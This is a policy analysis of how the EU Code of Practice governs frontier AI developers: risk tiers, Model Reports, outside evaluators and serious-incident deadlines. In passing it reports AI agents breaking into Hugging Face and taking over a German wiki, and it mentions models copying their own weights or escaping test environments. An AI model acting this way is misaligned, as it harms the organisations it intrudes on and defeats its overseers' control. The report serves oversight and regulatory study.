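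| Risk | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three tiers, the highest for finding and exploiting unknown flaws, or running new kinds of attack, without human help | One critical level: enough help with high-impact attacks to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| CBRN | Three tiers, the second for helping novices create known biological or chemical threats, the third for novel threats or fully automated production | One tracked and one critical level, both for helping people with low to medium resources |
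| Harmful manipulation | No tiers described; approach "exploratory" | One exploratory critical level: systematically changing beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings |
| Loss of control | Three tiers covering autonomy, deception and evasion of monitoring, mostly exploratory | A tracked level for stealth and awareness of its situation; critical levels for speeding up or automating AI research |

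A model that greatly helped human hackers but could not work alone might reach Google's critical level for cyber offence without reaching OpenAI's Tier 3. OpenAI's definition is easier to test in a laboratory, because testers can check whether a model finds and exploits the flaws. Google's definition is closer to the harm that matters, but applying it requires someone to estimate how much harm attackers would do with the model's help.

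The gap on manipulation is harder to reconcile with the Code, which does not let signatories replace tiers with other criteria for any of the four listed risks. Measure 4.1 requires a tier even if, as OpenAI argues, monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than testing beforehand. The unpublished version of OpenAI's Framework may contain one.

Google also sets "alert thresholds", meant to give warning before a model reaches a critical level. When a model reaches an alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and draws up a response plan. If Google judges that the risk is acceptable and the critical level is still distant, the plan may include changing the alert threshold. Such a change can be justified, for example if a test turned out to be too easy. Nuclear operators, by contrast, cannot change the threshold between green and white after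 a quarter of poor results.

Google can take other companies' models into account when it decides whether a release is acceptable. If a rival has already released a similarly capable model with few safeguards, Google considers the extra risk from its own release likely to be low. This is reasonable for a single decision, but if every developer applied it, the least careful company would be able to lower the standard for the rest. Google acknowledges the wider problem when it writes that some safeguards protect society only if all relevant organisations adopt them.

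Anthropic, like OpenAI, keeps two documents. Its Frontier Compliance Framework covers its legal duties and has its own tiers, while its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy covers what it considers best practice. The split is convenient for a company that wants to promise more than the law requires. It probably also makes it harder for the Commission to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary document.

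### Whether developers should set their own limits

The developer sets the threshold, measures its model against it and decides what risk is acceptable. The AI Office judges whether the developer did this adequately, but has no common figure to hold all signatories to. It does have some grounds to object, because signatories must justify their tiers in writing and keep their Frameworks at least "state of the art". It also sees every signatory's unredacted Framework, so it can notice when one company's tiers are much more lenient than the others'.

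One argument for leaving the choice to developers is that the science is immature. Google concedes that its assessments will often involve "some level of subjective analysis" for this reason. A second argument is the speed of change, which Anthropic gave as a reason for keeping the Code flexible when it announced its support. Astra's result on ExploitBench shows why a fixed threshold can become outdated. If the Commission had written a score on that test into law, it would have stopped distinguishing between models once they began to score 100 per cent.

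These are good arguments against fixing precise numbers in legislation, but weaker ones for letting each company choose its own. The NRC's threshold for emergency drills also came from expert agreement rather than data, yet it applied to every plant. The AI Office could similarly set common thresholds with the signatories, in guidance that it revises as the tests improve.

The Code is still an advance on what came before. CSET cites assessments which found that almost no AI companies had defined how much risk they would accept. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that the Code will shift companies towards safer practices. Signatories can still loosen a tier by updating their Framework at any time, as long as they record what changed and why and give the AI Office the new version within five business days. CSET therefore overstates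 the constraint when it argues that companies cannot adjust their tolerance just before a release because they define their tiers beforehand.

CSET notes that before the Code, undefined limits left companies wide discretion over how much risk to impose on society, and commercial interests could easily get in the way of caution. The Code narrows that discretion, but companies still choose how much risk is acceptable, so some of the commercial pressure remains. CSET also criticises the Code for requiring signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only in limited circumstances, which leaves the public little to scrutinise. When the final text came out, a group of Members of the European Parliament that included Brando Benifei and Axel Voss objected that its provisions on risk assessment and mitigation were weaker than before, according to Andrews in *European Commission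 receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. METR (2025), a research organisation that evaluates advanced models, published a template Framework based mainly on the Code, but said it did not believe the template reduced risks to acceptable levels. The remark concerns METR's own document, but it suggests that a company could produce most of the required paperwork without making its models safe enough.

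Outside testers could make up for part of this weakness. During negotiations over the Code, civil society groups wanted mandatory third-party audits, while AI companies preferred to assess themselves, according to *The AI Act's GPAI Code*. In *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), a survey of 76 experts, between 62 and 87 per cent agreed, depending on the risk, that third-party audits before release would be effective. Few such audits had taken place, so the survey measured what experts expected.

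The final Code is a compromise. A signatory that does not involve independent evaluators before release must explain in its Model Report which permitted exception applies. When evaluators do take part, they test the model, but the company still sets the risk tiers and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

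## What developers report routinely

Because signatories to the Code of Practice define their own risk tiers, the AI Office depends on them to explain how they apply those tiers to each model. They do so mainly in the Framework, which covers the whole company, and the Model Report, which covers one model. Signatories have to send both even when nothing has gone wrong, as US nuclear plants do with their quarterly data. The plants all report on common indicators, but the Code does not specify any safety measure that every signatory must report.

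### Documents and deadlines

These are the main deadlines in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code:

| Document | When the AI Office gets it | When the signatory must revisit it |
|---|---|---|
| Framework | Within five business days of internal approval, and again after each update | At least every 12 months from a model's release, or sooner if there is reason to doubt the Framework |
| Model Report | By the time the model goes on the market | When something undermines the safety justification, and at least every six months for the most capable models |
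| Details of architecture, evaluations and safeguards | On request | Continuously; the company keeps them for at least ten years after release |

Each year, a signatory reviews whether its Framework still suits its models and how it expects to develop and use them over the next 12 months. It also checks whether it has followed the Framework. It must record each departure and the reasons for it, and draw up a plan if there is a risk of more. A serious incident, a near miss or a marked change in a model's abilities can prompt an earlier review.

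A list of the times a company broke its own safety rules would be very useful to a regulator. But Measure 1.4 only requires signatories to send the Framework and its updates, so the AI Office may have to request the review.

The AI Office also receives the general documentation that every provider keeps on its models only if it asks for it. Under the Code's Transparency Chapter, reproduced in *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), each request must state its legal basis and purpose and cover only what is strictly necessary. The Model Report is therefore the main source of information about a particular model that the AI Office receives without asking.

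### What goes into a Model Report

Measures 7.1 to 7.5 set out the contents. The most important are:

- the company's justification for considering the risks acceptable, including its safety margins and the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold;
- how the company decided to go ahead, and whether outsiders influenced the decision;
- all evaluation results that matter for understanding the systemic risks, with an account of how the company ran and scored each test;
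- a comparison of the risks with safeguards in place and with the model's abilities fully drawn out;
- the safeguards and their limitations;
- how the company intends to develop the model further over the next six months.

Signatories must also include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if the AI Office asks. These samples help the AI Office interpret the scores. For example, a model may fail a test on biological weapons because it lacks the knowledge or because it refused to answer. A refusal is less reassuring because users sometimes find ways around it.

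The conditions under which the justification would fail are the closest thing in the report to a threshold that triggers a response. Suppose a company argues that its model is safe to release because filters block nearly all requests for help with biological weapons. One condition might be that users find a reliable way past the filters, in which case the company would have to repeat the full risk assessment and update the report. However, the company writes these conditions itself, and the Code does not require them to include a number. The AI Office also does not have to act when a condition is met.

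A signatory can send the full report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office believes it is acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report immediately, with its safety justification and any information on material changes to the wider risk landscape. If OpenAI put Astra on the EU market on its release date, 3 September 2026, it could have used this rule to send the complete evaluation results as late as 24 September.

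Even a report that meets the deadline gives the AI Office no time to object before release. In the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, the independent experts who led the drafting, explained that they made the report due at release because providers were worried about needing approval first. That draft still encouraged companies to send the report two weeks early, but the final text does not.

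### When the report needs an update

A signatory must update a Model Report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the report's safety justification. The Code's examples include new tools or further training that change what the model can do, a serious incident with a similar model, and better test methods that cast doubt on the earlier results. The update should follow within "a reasonable amount of time". If the signatory is changing the model, it must finish the new assessment and the update before releasing the change.

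There is also a fixed interval. Signatories must give the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for any model that is among their most capable on the market, based on a new run of the full risk assessment. Measure 7.6 allows three exceptions:

- the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (such as its access to tools) have not changed since the last report;
- the company will release a more capable model in less than a month;
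- the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for every systemic risk that the company has identified.

To use the last exception, a company must show that the model scores no higher than the reference model on benchmarks of general and risk-specific ability, apart from small increases that do not materially add to the risk. The company must also not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any other difference that would materially increase the risk. The reference model must either have passed a full assessment under the Code or have been on the market before the Code was published in July 2025. An older model that has not had a full assessment qualifies only if the company has no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

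Test results rarely change a signatory's duties by a fairly clear rule, but a low enough score can help free the company from six-monthly updates, external evaluations and publication. The rule works only in the company's favour, since a high score does not oblige the AI Office to look more closely.

The six-month interval may also matter less than it appears to. A company that releases a stronger model every few months may never have to update the report on an older one, because the older model soon stops being among its most capable. The AI Office would then receive a series of first reports on different models. These would keep it informed about the newest systems but make trends harder to follow than at a nuclear plant, where the NRC measures the same reactor every quarter.

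### Checks by outside evaluators

Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, signatories must have independent external evaluators test a model as part of the full risk assessment, in addition to their own tests. Evaluators count as independent if they have no financial, operational or management dependence on the signatory and are free to reach their own conclusions. They need expertise in the risk and adequate information security. The signatory must give them enough time, computing power and access to the model. Under the Code, at least 20 business days is appropriate for most evaluations.

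A signatory can do without outside evaluators if its model is similarly safe to a reference model, or safer. It can also do without them if it searches early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds no one qualified. In that case, it must treat the lack of outside testing as an additional uncertainty when it judges the risk. The exception for a failed search makes sense while few organisations can do this work, but companies could use it to avoid outside testing, since they run the search and assess the candidates themselves. The Code also does not specify how much caution the extra uncertainty should add.

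After release, Measure 3.5 requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to:

- the most capable version of the model on the market;
- that version's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers, if one is available;
- the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards.

The version with the fewest safeguards is especially useful because a refusal is weak evidence of what a model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. This duty also does not apply to similarly safe or safer models.

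The Code also bars a company from training its models on these evaluators' tests without permission, and from retaliating against them for publishing their findings, as long as they follow rules such as not deliberately disrupting the service. The company can delay publication by at most 30 business days, unless a longer delay is exceptionally necessary, for instance because disclosure would materially increase the risk.

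Model providers had lobbied for narrower terms. Their joint response to the second draft, the *Position Paper on v2 of the draft GPAI Code*, is held in the German parliament's lobby register and calls deep access to their models for outsiders "a red line". The providers wanted to limit evaluators to an API, the interface through which software sends requests to a model, and to decide whether results became public. The final Code accepts an API as one way to provide access after release, but it does not give companies that control over publication.

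### What the public can see

The full Model Report is confidential. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks". A Model Report summary describes the assessment results and safeguards in general terms. Signatories can leave out sensitive commercial information and anything that would weaken their safeguards if published.

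The stricter second draft would have required companies to publish the two documents themselves, with redactions, or something similar such as a system card, a developer's description of a model and its tests. Providers had already complained about an earlier version of this rule, saying that publishing Model Reports was too burdensome and went beyond what the Act required.

As a result, outsiders mostly have to judge the documents companies publish rather than the reports they file. They cannot check, for example, how well OpenAI justified its safety margin for Astra. The AI Office can compare all signatories' reports, but the Code does not require it to publish its conclusions.

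### The indicators that the drafters dropped

Article 56(4) of the AI Act foresaw something closer to the nuclear system. It provides for codes of practice to include key performance indicators (KPIs) "as appropriate". The second draft, which the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024) dates to 19 December 2024, proposed dozens of them, many with a numerical target. These are some of the proposals for a company's highest risk tier:

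| Proposed indicator | Target |
|---|---|
| Share of evaluations in a Model Report that are state of the art | 80% |
| Share of evaluations that the company re-runs every six months | 100% |
| Share of evaluations in a Model Report with reproduced results | 50% |
| Engineering hours spent on drawing out the model's abilities in tests, compared with the company's largest non-safety project | 75% |

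These indicators measure how thoroughly a company tests, so a dangerous model could meet every target. They still have some value, as does the NRC's indicator for emergency drills, which doesn't directly measure anything about the reactor either.

More seriously, companies could easily have raised some of the percentages without improving their testing. Suppose a company runs ten evaluations for its highest tier and seven are state of the art. Its score is 70 per cent, which misses the target. If it leaves two of the weaker evaluations out of the report, its score rises to seven out of eight, or 87.5 per cent, but the AI Office receives less information.

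The second draft's introduction also suggested "if-then" requirements, which came closer to indicator-triggered escalation. A model with a certain capability would need certain safeguards, and KPIs would track them. The drafters also wanted companies to define their risk tiers on a common scale where possible. Together, these ideas could have produced thresholds that meant roughly the same thing for every company, each with a response attached.

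The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March by the same group of experts, dropped all of this. The drafters included no KPIs and told readers not to expect any in the final text, writing only that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They also cut the "if-then" passage from the introduction. They removed the common scale because it conflicted with companies' freedom to define tiers in different ways, and replaced the fixed six-monthly re-evaluations with more flexible triggers to avoid "unnecessary work".

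The providers' position paper had objected to many of the KPIs and asked to replace the six-monthly re-evaluations with evaluations after material changes. This pressure probably had some effect, although the drafters did not give it as their reason for dropping the KPIs. They may also have found it hard to write good indicators in the time they had. In the second draft, they called the KPIs preliminary and attributed the gaps to a lack of time.

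Opinion outside the large developers was more mixed. ACT | The App Association welcomed the preliminary KPIs in its response to the second draft. In *EU's AI Code of Practice*, an article for the British trade association techUK, Maiziere (2025) called their removal a major change. Agence Europe's *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden* reported that twelve industry associations still found the reporting duties too cumbersome without the KPIs. Critics on the other side, including the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP) and Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2025), objected to weaker transparency in the third draft.

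Slaughter and May's *Copyright and the third draft of the EU GPAI Code* noted that the drafters had moved some of the KPIs into the text of the measures. A KPI on outside evaluators changed in a similar way. In the second draft, it called for a policy that let evaluators publish their findings after 60 days. The final Code turned this into a commitment and cut the usual maximum delay to 30 business days.

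The third draft also revived a more promising idea, the "systemic risk indicator", a number measuring how close a model was to the next risk tier, so that there would be warning before it got there. Signatories would have used their best efforts to express the main risks with these indicators, and would have considered defining at least one for each tier. Companies would still have chosen their own indicators, but the AI Office could have followed each company's numbers over time. The final Code leaves the indicators out. Under Measure 3.4, a signatory can estimate a risk in words alone, for example as "moderate" or "critical".

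The AI Office could still try to build indicators from the evaluation results in Model Reports. Refusal rates like the one OpenAI published for Astra would be comparable if all companies used the same requests under the same conditions at fixed intervals. Each company now chooses its own tests, so a lower refusal rate could mean weaker safeguards or harder requests. An independent party would also have to keep the requests secret and replace them regularly, because a company could train its model to refuse requests it already knew.

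## Reporting serious incidents

Signatories send the AI Office incident reports when something has gone wrong, in addition to the Framework and Model Reports they send regardless. Incident reporting is the most clearly graded part of the regime, because the deadline depends on the kind of harm involved.

Article 55(1)(c) of the EU AI Act requires providers of systemic-risk models to report serious incidents to the AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities "without undue delay". It doesn't specify a number of days. The specific deadlines are in the Code of Practice and apply only to signatories. Other providers have only the general standard, although the Commission would probably find it hard to accept delays from them that the Code rules out for signatories.

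### What counts as a serious incident

Under Article 3(49) of the Act, an incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to one of these outcomes:

- a person's death, or serious harm to a person's health;
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that are meant to protect fundamental rights;
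- serious harm to property or the environment.

All of these are harms that have already happened. If a model tries to copy itself to an outside server and fails, that is not a serious incident under the Act. The theft of a model's weights (its parameters) is probably not one either, at least until someone uses the stolen model to do damage.

The definition of a serious incident also refers to AI systems, while Article 55 applies to companies that provide models. This mismatch matters less for AI agents, because a model needs other software to do anything, and a model connected to tools is probably an AI system in the Act's sense. It matters more when another company's product malfunctions, because the developer of the underlying model may never see the fault.

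Under *Recital 115*, in the introduction to the Act, a provider should report when "the development or use of the model causes a serious incident". This supports a broad reading of the reporting duty, because the wording covers both harm done through other companies' products and accidents during development. But recitals only guide the interpretation of the law, so a company could still argue that the duty doesn't cover an accident in internal testing.

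The Code adds a category, the serious cybersecurity breach, which includes cyberattacks, the theft of model weights and a model copying its own weights. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority over any competing interpretation, so a company could argue that it only has to report a breach that also causes one of the harms listed in the Act. The broader reading, that it must report serious breaches even without such harm, seems better because signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risk, and a stolen model adds to that risk before anyone misuses it.

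These gaps already caused uncertainty in 2026. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents reportable, but warn that future incidents may not be. OpenAI filed a report after its agents took over a German wiki. Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*, doubts that this event met the definition of a serious incident, since nobody died, critical infrastructure kept running and serious harm to property is hard to see. A Commission spokesperson said in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* that OpenAI filed no formal report for another security incident, known as RubyGems.

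### How the Commission reads the definition

The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* gives the most detailed official interpretation of "serious incident", the term defined in Article 3(49). It covers a separate reporting duty for high-risk AI systems and expressly excludes general-purpose models. But both duties rely on the same definition, so the draft suggests how the Commission might interpret it for models too.

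Under the draft, an incident counts as a cause if the harm "in its concrete form" would not have occurred without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI system misreads a medical scan and leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. The draft includes harm from misuse only if the provider could reasonably have foreseen the misuse.

Serious harm to health includes any condition that puts a person in hospital or prolongs their stay. Harm to property is serious if the owner can no longer use the property for its intended purpose, and the damage should exceed 5 per cent of the purchase price. Disruption of infrastructure is irreversible if, for instance, it destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or essential records that nobody can reliably restore.

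The Act does not use the word "serious" for infringements of fundamental rights, but the draft would make them reportable only if they significantly interfere with rights on a large scale. An example is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity. The Commission's reason is that authorities would otherwise receive many reports that call for no action.

### The Code's deadlines

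Measure 9.3, in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the Code, sets these deadlines for the initial report:

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or an infringement of fundamental-rights obligations | 15 days |

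These are presumably calendar days, since the Code specifies "business days" elsewhere. The reporting period starts when the signatory becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be long after the incident itself. The signatory needs only a reasonably likely suspicion, not proof, that the model caused the harm. The Code allows later reports only in exceptional circumstances.

The deadlines make more sense as a measure of urgency than of severity, since an attack on a power grid or a stolen model can do further damage within hours. They reflect severity only roughly, because providers have twice as long to report a death as a cyberattack, and the deadline is the same for one death as for a hundred.

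The initial report covers seven points:

1. when the incident started and ended;
2. the harm and who suffered it;
3. the chain of events that led to it;
4. the model involved;
5. the available evidence of the model's role;
6. what the company has done or plans to do in response;
7. what, if anything, it recommends that the authorities do.

Later reports add a root cause analysis, which must describe the outputs that contributed to the incident, the inputs that produced them, and any safeguards that failed or were bypassed. The company also reports any related patterns it has found while monitoring the model, and records anything it does not yet know. More severe incidents require more detail.

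Signatories must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until an incident is resolved. They must then submit a final report, including the root cause, within 60 days of the resolution. They can cover several similar incidents in one set of reports if they meet the deadlines for the first incident. They must keep their records for at least five years.

On 4 November 2025 the Commission published a template for these reports, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents involving general-purpose AI models*. It follows the Code's list of contents. The law firm act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* points out that the template has no field to show whether a report is initial, intermediate or final. This small flaw could make it harder for the AI Office to track overdue reports.

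Under the Code, reporting an incident is also not an admission of wrongdoing. act legal compares this to the EU's rules on personal data breaches, under which a notification does not automatically lead to a penalty. The assurance matters because the company decides whether an unclear event is serious enough to report. Regulators can still investigate what the report reveals.

### A breach, day by day

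Suppose a signatory sells a coding agent, and a criminal uses it to break into a payroll company and steal the records of 200,000 employees. The reporting might go as follows:

| Day | What happens | Effect under the Code |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Newspapers report the break-in | No deadline yet, because nothing points to the model |
| 3 | The developer's logs show that one account used the agent to probe the payroll company's servers | If this makes the model's involvement reasonably likely, the report is due on day 8 |
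| 6 | The payroll company's logs show the same commands | If the clock starts only now, the report is due on day 11 |
| 8 | The developer sends its initial report, but does not yet know how the criminal got past the safeguards | The next report is due within four weeks |
| 36 | It sends an intermediate report, explaining that the criminal had split the attack into harmless-looking requests | Another update is due by day 64 if the incident is still unresolved |
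| 50 | It has helped the payroll company to limit the damage, added a filter and reassessed the risk, and considers the incident resolved | The final report is due by day 110 |

The company must first judge when it became aware of the incident. On day 3 a junior analyst may be convinced by the logs while a manager wants confirmation, and the Code does not specify whose knowledge counts. A company that never looked at its logs might not become aware at all. To prevent this, Measure 9.1 requires signatories to check sources such as police and media reports, social media, research papers and incident databases. They must also tell users and the companies that build on their models about any channels for reporting incidents directly. The Code's introduction says companies should record relevant information before an incident, since they may otherwise lose or overwrite it.

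Causation is harder to settle. It is clear if the agent wrote the program that broke into the servers. But if the agent only listed the servers, and the criminal then got in with a stolen password, the developer could argue that the break-in would have happened anyway. The draft guidance's test doesn't clearly resolve this second case, because the result depends on how exactly one describes the harm.

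The developer also has to decide whether the breach is serious, a word the Code does not define here. The theft of 200,000 people's records almost certainly qualifies and access to an empty test server probably does not, but many real breaches fall between the two.

The category can also change as the facts emerge. If the payroll company also ran systems for hospitals and the criminal deleted patient records, the two-day deadline might apply, but only if the loss was irreversible. It could take a week to find out whether the backups worked. For high-risk systems, the European Commission's draft guidance recommends an initial report if this is still unclear after two days. The Code has no equivalent advice. Its rule on suspicion addresses doubts about whether the model caused the disruption, but not about whether the disruption is permanent.

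Finally, the developer decides when the incident is resolved. Under the Code's glossary, it must first have taken corrective measures to repair the harm, if possible, and to assess and mitigate the related systemic risks. A developer that closes the case too early no longer has to send four-weekly updates. There is no overall limit on how long a case can stay open, so the final report may come many months after the incident.

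### Near misses

The Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. If the payroll company's defences had stopped the attack at the last moment, it would have been a near miss. The agent would have had the same abilities and the same weakness in its safeguards, but the developer would have had no deadline for reporting them.

Near misses still affect what signatories themselves must do. Under Measure 2.1, a signatory takes them into account when it identifies a model's systemic risks. Under Measure 1.3, it must reassess its Framework if near misses involving its own or similar models suggest that the risks are no longer acceptable. Near misses can also lead to an update of the Model Report.

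Hennis describes this as a two-tier structure, with a high threshold for reporting events and a much lower one for tracking them. Some information from the lower tier reaches the AI Office, because a serious incident report must include any connected patterns the company has detected, which can include data on near misses. But the AI Office receives this only after a serious incident, when a warning is less useful.

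There are reasons not to set a deadline for reporting incidents that could have happened but didn't. Article 55 requires reports only on serious incidents, and the Code is meant to help companies comply with the Act. That category is also very broad. A popular model may receive thousands of dangerous requests a day, and the AI Office would learn little from a report on each one the model refuses.

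A regular count with a narrower definition would avoid most of this problem. For instance, companies could report each quarter how often a model got past the limits of its test environment. The NRC similarly counts unplanned reactor shutdowns, or scrams. Most harm nobody, but frequent ones can signal problems that could later lead to an accident. So few providers have systemic-risk duties that the AI Office could probably handle the reports.

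### The separate duty for high-risk systems

Article 73 of the Act has its own reporting duty for providers of high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. These companies generally report to the authority that supervises products in the country where the incident occurred. The European Commission's *Article 73* shows how the two duties differ:

| | Systemic-risk models | High-risk systems |
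|---|---|---|
| Source of the deadlines | The voluntary Code | The Act |
| Clock starts when the company learns of | its model's involvement | the incident |
| Infrastructure disruption | 2 days | 2 days |
| Cybersecurity breach | 5 days | No separate deadline |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days, or 2 for a widespread infringement |
| Deadline for the authority to act | None | 7 days |

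A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms the collective interests of people in several member states. For high-risk systems, the reporting period can also start when the deployer, the organisation using the system, learns of the incident. The provider must report before the deadline if it has established that a link between the system and the incident is reasonably likely. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later study of the causes.

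A single event can fall under both duties. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the July 2026 amendments gave the AI Office sole supervision of AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or group provides both, and the office also receives serious incident reports about those systems. A company that sold a high-risk recruitment tool based on its own model might then have to report the same failure to the AI Office twice, under two sets of rules.

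The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives 2 August 2026 as the date when the article's reporting duty takes effect. But the amendments postponed the high-risk rules until December 2027 at the earliest, and longer for systems built into regulated products, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The original proposal delayed three sections of Chapter III, including the one on classifying systems as high-risk, according to William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal* (2025). Article 73 is in a different chapter, so if the final law kept that approach, the reporting duty may already formally apply, but to few or no systems.

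The guidance is also late. The Act required the Commission to issue guidance on Article 73 by 2 August 2025, but the Commission did not publish a draft for comment until 26 September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). In its proposal for the amendments that November, the Commission listed the guidance as still in preparation, and it does not appear to have published a final version since. For systemic-risk models, it seems to have issued only the reporting template, which does not explain how serious an incident has to be to be reported.

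### What follows a report

Article 73 gives the national authority seven days to take "appropriate measures" but lets it decide what those are. Article 55 has no such deadline. Once a report on a systemic-risk model arrives, neither the Act nor the Code requires the AI Office to open an inquiry, test the model or even reply. The Code's list of what a report should contain mentions the regulator's response only where it allows the company to recommend one. A late report could itself infringe the Act and lead to a fine, but the Commission would decide that too.

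In the nuclear system, the NRC itself rates the significance of a finding and must carry out a broader inspection if the rating is yellow. Under the Code, the company chooses the incident's category, which sets the deadline for the company's report. An incident with a two-day deadline and one with a fifteen-day deadline could therefore lead to the same response from the AI Office, or to none.

There is a case for leaving the response open, because if every report led to an inspection, companies would have another reason to decide that an unclear event was not serious. The NRC's staff recognised a similar problem when they proposed to stop counting white findings that plants identify themselves. A smaller commitment would carry less of this risk. For example, the AI Office could commit to giving the company its assessment of the incident within a set period and explaining whether it planned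 further steps.

Outsiders also cannot easily tell how the reporting works in practice. There appears to be no official count of the serious incidents that companies have reported under Article 55. The Commission has confirmed individual reports, such as the one on the German wiki described in The Brussels Times' *EU launches investigation into new incident of OpenAI's takeover* (2026). But according to Hennis, it did not disclose when it received that report or under which article OpenAI had filed it, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI met a deadline.

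Companies have not filled this gap. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) found no published framework for reporting serious incidents at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta or xAI. In September 2026, OpenAI promised that within weeks it would have a framework for disclosing such events (Constantin, *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, 2026). At the end of November, *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) still described companies as deciding how, when and what to report. Even an official total would need careful interpretation, because a company with many reports might have more accidents than its rivals or be more willing to report them.

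## What can start an inquiry

Incident reports are one of six ways a concern about a general-purpose model can reach the AI Office. These differ in who can use them and what obligations the Commission has to the sender.

| Route | Who can use it | How the Commission weighs the evidence | What the Commission has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The AI Office itself | Case by case | Nothing specific |
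| Complaint | Companies that build AI systems on general-purpose models | Case by case | Examine it, and tell the sender if it is ineligible |
| Qualified alert | The scientific panel | Case by case, though an alert can rest on the training-compute threshold | Decide within two weeks whether to act |
| Incident report | Providers of systemic-risk models | Case by case | Nothing specific |
| Whistleblower report | People with a professional link to a provider | Case by case | Reply by deadlines that it set itself |
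| Public disclosure | Anyone | Case by case | Nothing specific |

None of these routes obliges the Commission to open an inquiry.

### The AI Office's own monitoring

Under *Article 89* of the AI Act, the AI Office may take "the necessary actions" to monitor whether providers comply, including whether signatories follow the Code of Practice. The Frameworks and Model Reports that signatories send are the obvious starting point. According to *Recital 162*, the AI Office can investigate on its own initiative, in response to what its monitoring finds, or at the request of national market surveillance authorities.

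Article 89 sets no minimum amount of monitoring. The NRC carries out baseline inspections, but the AI Office could in principle go years without monitoring a provider.

The amount of monitoring will depend largely on staffing. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that the evaluation unit had 36 people a few days before the Commission gained its enforcement powers. McNeil (2026), in *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*, reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. It is unclear how far the two figures overlap.

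Three civil society groups want the EU to have more staff and the ability to check providers' claims about matters such as computing power and evaluation results. In an open letter that Uuk (2026) summarises in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, they argue that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves. The groups seem right, because an office that mainly reads companies' documents will mostly find the problems that companies chose to describe.

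### Complaints from companies that build on a model

Article 89 also gives downstream providers, the companies whose AI systems run on a general-purpose model, the right to complain that the model's provider has broken the Act. The complaint must give a contact point at the model's provider, describe the facts, cite the relevant provisions and explain why the complainant believes the model's provider broke them.

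The Commission set out how downstream providers can complain on 31 July 2026, in its *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*. Complainants email a signed form, explain why they qualify as downstream providers, and attach evidence if they can. They can allege a breach of any duty in Articles 53 to 55, from technical documentation to the mitigation of systemic risks. Complaints about documentation will probably be the most common, because downstream providers notice when documents are missing but rarely see how the developer tested for biological risks, for example.

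Complainants cannot stay anonymous. PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems* points out that a company may be accusing a provider it depends on, that the provider can read the file to defend itself, and that the Commission keeps the file for ten years after closing it. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the procedural regulation for model evaluations and fines, the provider gets access to the file only after the Commission has sent it preliminary findings, and the Commission can redact confidential information. These rules offer some protection, but a small company might still prefer not to complain.

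The procedural regulation also gives complainants a right to be heard, but only if their complaint leads the Commission to open proceedings that could end in a fine. The Commission must then let them comment before it closes the proceedings without a decision against the provider.

Members of the public have no equivalent channel. The European Commission's *AI Act complaints tool* is open to any person or organisation, but it excludes alleged breaches of Articles 53 to 55. If a model's agents broke into an organisation's servers, the organisation could file a formal complaint about the model's provider only if it also sold a system built on a general-purpose model. Otherwise, it could write to the AI Office and hope the office followed up on its own initiative.

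### How a qualified alert works

The scientific panel can send the AI Office a qualified alert on either of two grounds. Under the European Commission's *Article 90*, the panel must have "reason to suspect" that:

- a general-purpose model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level"; or
- a model meets the conditions in Article 51 for classification as a systemic-risk model.

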